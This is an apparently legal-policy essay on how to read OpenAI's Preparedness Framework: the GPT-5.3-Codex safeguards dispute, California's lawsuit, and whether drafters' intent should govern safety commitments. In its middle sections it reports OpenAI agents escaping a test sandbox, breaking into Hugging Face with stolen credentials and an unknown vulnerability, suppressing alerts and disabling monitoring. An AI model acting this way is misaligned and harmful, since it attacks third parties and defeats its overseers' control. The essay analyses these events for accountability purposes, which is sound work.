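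This leaves room for reasonable doubt about the model's autonomy, and OpenAI handled doubt inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, including by automating complete cyber operations, but for autonomy it relied on not having seen the capability. If OpenAI had applied the cautious standard to both, the safeguards would have been much harder to avoid. The definitions overlap, since long-range autonomy includes the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI could reply that a model may be able to complete an attack assigned by a human without being able to choose and pursue one alone, but it had no reliable test for that difference.

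### What the two readings require

Appendix C.2 makes the dispute narrower than it first appears. Autonomy matters on both readings, but at different points.

| | If autonomy is a condition | If autonomy is not a condition |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the safeguards necessary | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy | High cyber capability |
| Effect of showing that the model lacks autonomy | OpenAI needs no safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI has one way of showing that the risk is low enough |
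| Effect of not knowing | OpenAI can go ahead until it finds evidence of autonomy | OpenAI must show safety in another way, or limit internal use |

The last row shows the practical difference. The lack of a good test helps OpenAI on its own reading but hurts it on the critics' reading, because the appendix suggests using evaluations of long-range autonomy to show that a model cannot act alone, and OpenAI did not have robust ones.

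OpenAI could have tried another method from the appendix, such as showing that the model has good values, follows instructions reliably, lacks the access it would need to do harm, or works under effective oversight. For oversight, it had been monitoring internally deployed models for five months, including all internal use of Codex in standard set-ups. But OpenAI checked the models' actions only after they happened. It admitted that it therefore could not prevent harm in a way "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It did think the monitoring results suggested that the model had little tendency towards misalignment.

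This admission is credible because it goes against OpenAI's interest. It also makes it hard to see how OpenAI could have complied if the critics' reading is right. OpenAI could have argued that its internal use was not "large-scale", a term it never defined. But that would be hard to argue for a company that monitors all its staff's use of a model, and OpenAI did not try. Whether OpenAI kept to its framework therefore probably depends on what the row means.

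California took no public action on the complaint at the time. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project had also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

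### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models did roughly what the cybersecurity row warned about. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they escaped from a sandbox during testing and broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks on their own.

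OpenAI called it a warning shot. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the company wrote that highly capable agents could now work around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This description is close to OpenAI's own definition of long-range autonomy. Having described its agents this way, OpenAI can no longer easily argue that they lack the capability, so on either reading it would need safeguards against misalignment before using such models internally on a large scale.

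The attack shows that the danger was real, and that a company can fail to notice when its models have become autonomous enough to cause it. It does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier, because models had improved in the meantime and the July models included experimental ones.

It is less clear that the row covered the July tests, because it refers to "internal deployment". OpenAI could argue that testing a model is part of developing it and does not count as deployment. The framework supports this distinction. A High model must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but OpenAI promised only appropriate security controls during development. Only a Critical model must have the full safeguards during development.

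A critic could still cite the framework's promise of security controls without having to prove anything about autonomy. OpenAI wrote that for High models it would isolate workloads and have staff on call around the clock to detect and respond to security incidents. California alleges that in July OpenAI overlooked signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI might answer that it wrote these controls mainly to stop people from stealing or misusing its models, although they also cover threats from inside the company.

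### The Critical threshold

If the July models were Critical, the framework required much more. Under the cybersecurity row for Critical models, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI defined the threshold in two ways, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- The model can find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.
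- The model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when it has only a high-level goal.

The attack is far from proof that the models met the first definition. One company is not "many" critical systems, and a model that exploits one unknown vulnerability may be unable to find others of every severity. However, the models may have been capable of more than they did in July.

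The second definition is harder to dismiss. Over several days, the agents carried out a whole attack that no human had directed. Whether their strategy was "novel" and their target "hardened" is debatable, because OpenAI did not define either word. The strategy may not count as novel, since stolen credentials are one of the oldest methods in hacking. The High threshold mentions "reasonably hardened targets" and the Critical one drops "reasonably", so Critical presumably requires a better-defended target. The attack's success doesn't show how good Hugging Face's defences were.

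The column on risks helps to interpret "novel". In the row for Critical models, OpenAI's examples of novel cyber operations include one that uses new zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. The July attack fits this description. OpenAI would have difficulty objecting to using the column to help show that a model is Critical, since its argument about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the same column to narrow the safeguards required for a High model.

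This comparison is limited because OpenAI went further for GPT-5.3-Codex, using the column to add a condition that the safeguards column lacked. A critic who says that a zero-day makes an attack novel only uses the column to explain an undefined word. The column doesn't explain "hardened" in the same way, so even a reader who accepts the point about novelty could reasonably conclude that the July models were High.

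OpenAI also wrote in the framework that models it *forecasts* will reach Critical capability need extra safeguards during development too, and that it expected to update the framework before it had any such model. So it matters what OpenAI's staff expected of the July models before the tests. For once, internal papers would be good evidence on this point, because the framework makes the company's own forecast part of the test.

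### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He brought his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Neither is a direct claim for a penalty under SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so SB 53 could still become part of the case.

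According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as court orders and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. The $2,500 is far below the maximum penalty under SB 53, but the total may not be smaller, because a court may find a great many violations when a company makes misleading statements to the public.

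Bonta's approach mostly avoids the kind of argument the Midas Project had with OpenAI. He alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, and that its experiments took place under strict control and constant oversight. He says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without adequate monitoring. A court would ask what members of the public were likely to understand from the assurances and whether that understanding was accurate, so it would not need to know what the framework's drafters meant by "internal deployment".

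He does accuse OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but he does not name them there. If he means the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will probably argue about what the framework required. If he means unpublished rules, the drafters' intent may count for more, because the only readers were the staff who had to follow them. A breach of such rules could help show that OpenAI's public assurances were false, but the public cannot have relied on the rules themselves.

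Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. These are incidents OpenAI reported, not proven cyberattacks. NPR also reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI had described this danger in the cybersecurity row in 2025.

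OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI companies had found. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Four days before the state sued, advocacy groups brought their own case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same competition law.

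In its defence, OpenAI may cite the section of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that contains the disputed note. There it told the public five months before the attack that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm. The disclosure was frank, but it concerned staff using Codex, not experiments on unreleased models. The state could use the court's reasoning in the Gerber fruit snacks case to answer that people who hear a general assurance of safety should not have to check section 5.2.1.5 of a technical report to learn that it is wrong.

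## Should an AI safety commitment be read by its drafters' intent?

No court has decided whether a developer's account of what it meant can settle what its safety framework requires, and scholars seem to have written little about it. Most published work connecting theories of interpretation with AI is about how an AI system should understand the rules people give it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) applies debates in legal philosophy to that problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites Scalia and Garner's treatise, applies ideas about statutes to it, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines textualism and purposivism for readers without legal training. The arguments below about companies' promises therefore extend the legal debates by analogy, and others could reasonably draw the analogies differently.

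The work on AI systems doesn't apply directly to safety commitments, because an instruction and a promise serve different people. The employer in Mac Callum's example asked for ashtrays because he wanted them, so his assistant should have worked out what he wanted. OpenAI takes the same view of its models, and in October 2026 it revised its rules for their behaviour so that they should understand what people intend "rather than simply following instructions literally", according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A promise, by contrast, limits what the person making it may do. Other people rely on those limits, and they can't do so if the limits depend on an intention the promiser never told them about.

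### How the objections change

The objection that a group has no single intention is much weaker for a company. Legislators vote as equals and often disagree, while a company has a chain of command. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework, which states that the company's leaders can act without the Safety Advisory Group. A judge looking for the adopters' intention might therefore have to consider only one person's. But that person may never have considered the disputed words, which are in one cell of a table in a 21-page document.

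It also matters less that staff wrote the document and their superiors may not have read it closely. Senators could fairly say that a committee report was not theirs, but a company cannot disown a framework it published in its own name, just as the new managers in *SI Management* could not disown the partnership agreement.

Scalia's constitutional argument has no direct equivalent here, because Article I does not govern companies. But a similar problem arises under SB 53, which requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework with a justification. A company could avoid that requirement if it could narrow its duties by explaining what it had meant. Manning worried that Congress would pass vague texts and leave its committees to complete them. A company has even more to gain from leaving its text vague, because the people who complete the text are also bound by it.

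A company can openly reserve some power to interpret its own commitments. OpenAI did this on one point by giving the Safety Advisory Group the final word when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and readers had notice of that. OpenAI did not expressly reserve the same power over the wording of the safeguards.

The objection about manipulation is much stronger for AI safety commitments. Cross found that the minority party's staff review committee reports before publication, and Levin could contradict Graham and Kyl in the Senate. Nobody with opposing interests has to approve a company's explanation of its own framework. The company may also have a lot of money at stake. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives some idea of what a company can save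 by deciding that a safeguard is unnecessary.

Selective quotation is also harder to expose. Scalia's clerk could search the whole legislative history in *Conroy* because it was public, but outsiders cannot search a company's internal papers unless a lawsuit makes them public, as Musk's did with Brockman's private notes.

A company can also keep adding to the record after a dispute has begun. On 18 November 2026, two days after California sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post about its current safety practices. The post separates a research stage, when the company trains and tests models in sandboxes, from internal deployment, when employees use models "for practical work". Under that definition, the July tests were research, so the framework's safeguards for internal deployment would not have applied to them. OpenAI may not have had the lawsuit in mind when it wrote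 this. But if a court used the post to decide what "internal deployment" meant in April 2025, it would let a defendant define its own duty after the event.

The objection about the cost of research is mostly weaker for AI safety commitments. A lawyer can read a framework, its earlier versions and the launch announcement in a day, which is far less work than searching decades of congressional debates. Internal papers are the exception, because someone has to obtain and sort them.

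Finally, judges sometimes read a badly written statute generously because the legislature may take years to fix it, but a company can fix its own text quickly. OpenAI promised in February 2026 to make its meaning more explicit in future versions, and by August it was preparing one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had apparently not published a new version by early December. A full rewrite understandably takes time, particularly while the company is changing its safeguards, but OpenAI could have fixed the cybersecurity row in an afternoon by adding a condition about autonomy to one cell.

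### The case for following intent

The simplest argument for intent is that people make mistakes when they write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, claims "27/7/365 incident response capabilities". OpenAI obviously meant 24 hours a day. A more consequential slip appears in Appendix C.2 of the Preparedness Framework, where somebody pasted the definition of value alignment into the entry for a lack of autonomy. Nobody should hold OpenAI to the literal reading of that entry, which would let it argue that a model cannot act alone only if it also showed that the model has good values.

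Reading a commitment by its drafters' intent can also close loopholes. Suppose a company promises to put certain safeguards in place before it "deploys" a model, then lets five thousand employees use the model for months and calls this a test. The word "deploys" may be loose enough to allow this, but the drafters would probably say they never meant to allow it.

Old wording may also fit new systems badly. When OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, its examples of frontier models were o1 and o3, and it defined the Critical threshold for cybersecurity by what "the model" can do. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents. The drafters were worried about catastrophic attacks, and it is hard to believe they would have cared whether one agent or several hundred carried them out. But a very literal reader could apply the threshold only to what a single agent would have achieved alone.

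The most serious argument is that if outsiders hold a company to every unfortunate phrase, its lawyers will remove the phrases it could break. Two OpenAI documents show what this could look like. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI now names as its framework under SB 53, repeats the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks almost word for word. But the Preparedness Framework lists specific safeguards for a High model, including the disputed one for internal deployment. In the newer document, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that bring risks to "acceptable levels", and it covers internal use only "in some cases". The Midas Project could hardly have based its complaint on such wording.

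OpenAI has not said that it chose the wording to avoid such complaints, and there are other explanations. The document also has to satisfy a European code of practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law, and that framework was already fairly vague. In the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) called the framework's High standard for safeguards "super vague" months before SB 53 became law. Still, the incentive exists, and contra proferentem does little to counter it, because the rule helps a reader choose between two meanings and a promise to do what is "appropriate" has one very broad meaning.

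Most of these arguments support reading a framework sensibly, which does not require asking the company what it meant. Any reader can see that a day doesn't have 27 hours. In *Chartbrook*, the House of Lords corrected an obvious mistake in a contract without relying on the negotiations. Anyone can also see from the public text that a rule about catastrophic attacks should cover a group of agents. A company using the loophole would have the least reason of anyone to volunteer evidence of its drafters' intent. The company's own account matters mainly when the text and its visible purpose leave the answer open or point the other way, and in those cases readers could not have known what the company meant.

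The argument about vagueness is harder to answer. But specific promises are not much better than vague ones if a company is allowed to reinterpret them later, because they then bind it less. Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of detail. Courts could also impose a small penalty when a company made an honest mistake and corrected it quickly, as SB 53 may already allow.

### Drafters who disagree or leave

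In its note on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI referred to "our intended meaning" but did not say whose meaning that was. "Our" could refer to the staff who drafted the table, the Safety Advisory Group that reviewed it, or the executive who approved it. The people in these roles can change quickly. Members of the group serve one-year terms, and OpenAI expects its chair to rotate. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports a *Financial Times* claim that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains. Whoever is right, the people who discussed a framework's wording may well have left the company by the time a court considers it.

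Drafters who have left the company are hard to rely on as witnesses to what they meant, because some still own shares in it and others may have left after losing an argument about safety. The best evidence of their intent is whatever they wrote before anyone disputed the passage. Without such evidence, present managers who claim to state the drafters' intent are giving their own view of what the rule should be. The company is still bound by what its former employees wrote, but its new managers can't learn from that obligation what the drafters were thinking.

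The drafters may also have disagreed. If half of OpenAI's team wanted safeguards against misalignment for every model with High cyber capability, and the other half wanted them only for autonomous models, they could have agreed on a table that mentions autonomy under risks but not under safeguards. Each side would have expected to win the argument later. Lord Wilberforce observed that businesses negotiating contracts do this.

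There is no evidence that it happened at OpenAI, but the drafters seem to have left some questions about autonomy open. In the framework's entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that it would decide "as this category matures" how autonomy should affect its governance, including when safeguards for internal deployment should apply. OpenAI listed the safeguards report for autonomous models only as a "potential response". If the drafters put off deciding how autonomy should affect internal safeguards, they may have had no shared intention for the 2026 note to report.

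A court in this position should look at what the company told outsiders, rather than count how many drafters held each view. The company agreed to let the public rely on the published text, not on what the drafters privately hoped.

### Four rules compared

A reader who has to decide what a framework requires could use any of at least four rules:

- the text alone;
- the text plus what the company said publicly when it adopted the framework;
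- any statement by the company, at any time, but only against it;
- whatever the company says it intended, whenever it says so.

The company in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute claims to have meant less than it wrote, but these rules also need testing on a company that said more than it wrote. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to "test every new model for dangerous biological capabilities before release". The same day, its chief executive explains on the company's website that "release" includes giving a model to its own staff. Six months later, its head of safety tells a legislative hearing that a major update counts as a "new model". The company then gives its staff an untested model and later sells a major update without testing it. When challenged, it replies that both officials were speaking loosely.

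| Rule | GPT-5.3-Codex | The invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Safeguards probably required, whether or not the model was autonomous | Staff use is probably allowed; the update is doubtful |
| Text plus public statements at adoption | The same, because those statements do not settle the point | Staff use is a breach; the update is still doubtful |
| Any statement, but only against the company | Safeguards required; OpenAI cannot use its note, but critics can use its admissions | Both are breaches |
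| The company's stated intent at any time | Safeguards required only if the model was autonomous | No clear breach, because the company disowns both explanations |

The word "probably" in the GPT-5.3-Codex column is partly a concession to OpenAI. Its staff were slow to notice the ambiguity, but at least one outsider noticed it when the framework came out. Stein-Perlman wrote then that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. He added in a footnote that perhaps this applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". He was critical of the company, which he called "very untrustworthy on AI safety", and he was writing before GPT-5.3-Codex existed.

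His post is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to excuse itself, and it weakens Calvin's view that the text is clear. It doesn't show that OpenAI's reading is better. Stein-Perlman thought the broader reading more likely, and a court that finds the wording unclear could still read it against the company that wrote it.

OpenAI's statements at adoption change little. In the framework's change log, OpenAI wrote that it was planning safeguards "tailored to the specific risks they are intended to address". This fits its later explanation, because the risk in question requires an autonomous model. The log is part of the framework, so even someone who follows the text alone can use it. OpenAI's announcement at the time, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, lists long-range autonomy among the areas that did not yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking, which is consistent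 with either reading.

Following the text alone is predictable and encourages careful drafting, but it lets the hypothetical developer win people's trust with a generous explanation on launch day and then ignore that explanation. Accepting whatever intent the developer states, whenever it states it, is worse, because the developer can escape both of its officials' explanations simply by disavowing them.

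Lord Steyn's version of *Pepper v Hart*, applied to a safety framework, would allow a company's statements to be used only against the company, and this rule works better for a company's commitment than for a statute. A statute read this way could mean one thing for the government and another for a private employer, but a safety framework binds only the company that wrote it. The rule is still unfair to a company that openly explained a limit on its promise from the start, and it makes every careless remark a possible liability.

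OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the company's first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, is a real example of this difficulty. The framework's first definition of Critical covers only what a model can do "without human intervention". In the announcement, OpenAI instead wrote "without a person guiding each step", which would also include a model that needs occasional help. If OpenAI later refused to treat such a model as Critical, a critic could quote the announcement. But it would be harsh to hold a company to one sentence that was probably meant as a summary for general readers.

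The best rule would probably let either side use what the company said publicly when it adopted the framework. Later statements would count only against the company, and only if they were clear and came from someone with authority to speak for it, much as the International Law Commission requires for a state's declaration. They would also apply only to the company's later conduct. The company could withdraw a statement, but only openly and for the future, as it would amend the framework itself. Under this rule, OpenAI probably needed the safeguards, and the invented developer committed both breaches.

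The combined rule depends on the date because a company has less reason to slant its explanation when it first adopts a framework. At that point it usually can't tell which reading will suit it a year later, whereas it knows which reading it needs once it has a model ready to release.

The rule may lead companies to explain themselves less, since later explanations can only hurt them. OpenAI's note at least told outsiders how the company was reading the row, and without it they could not have criticised that reading. A regulator could weaken this disincentive by asking for a smaller penalty when a company discloses a problem promptly.

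### What different readers need

The combined rule is meant for a court deciding whether a company has broken its framework. A court would need the company's internal papers for other questions, such as whether an official honestly believed a statement about compliance.

A regulator can avoid some of these disputes by asking the company what a passage means before it releases a model. A written answer would be good evidence between the two of them, because both knew about it before the release. If the answer stayed confidential, it should not affect what the public can expect, just as a secret understanding between a treaty's first parties should not bind a state that joins later. A regulator is also often more interested in the next model than the last one. It can accept the company's intended meaning for the future, once the company has put it in the text, and still hold past conduct to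 the old wording. OpenAI has made a forward-looking promise of this kind under the European code. If it finds that it has not followed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it will draw up a plan to correct this and update the document as appropriate.

Members of the public mostly hear general assurances and seldom read the framework. For them, the best test is what a reasonable person would take the company to be claiming, as in American advertising law. But companies also write frameworks for specialists, who study the details and explain them to everyone else. A court should read a technical term such as "long-range autonomy" as those specialists would, but it should not let a company use their knowledge to defend an assurance that misled ordinary people.

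The company's own staff have the best reason to follow the drafters' intent. An engineer who must decide quickly whether colleagues may use a new model can and should ask the people who wrote the rule. OpenAI promised to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and to let employees request summaries of its recommendations. If these records show how the group understood a rule before anyone disputed it, they are much better evidence than a note written afterwards.

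But OpenAI also invited its employees to report possible violations of the framework, and to do that they need to be able to rely on its text. If the framework means whatever the company's leaders say they intended, an employee could never show that those leaders had broken it.
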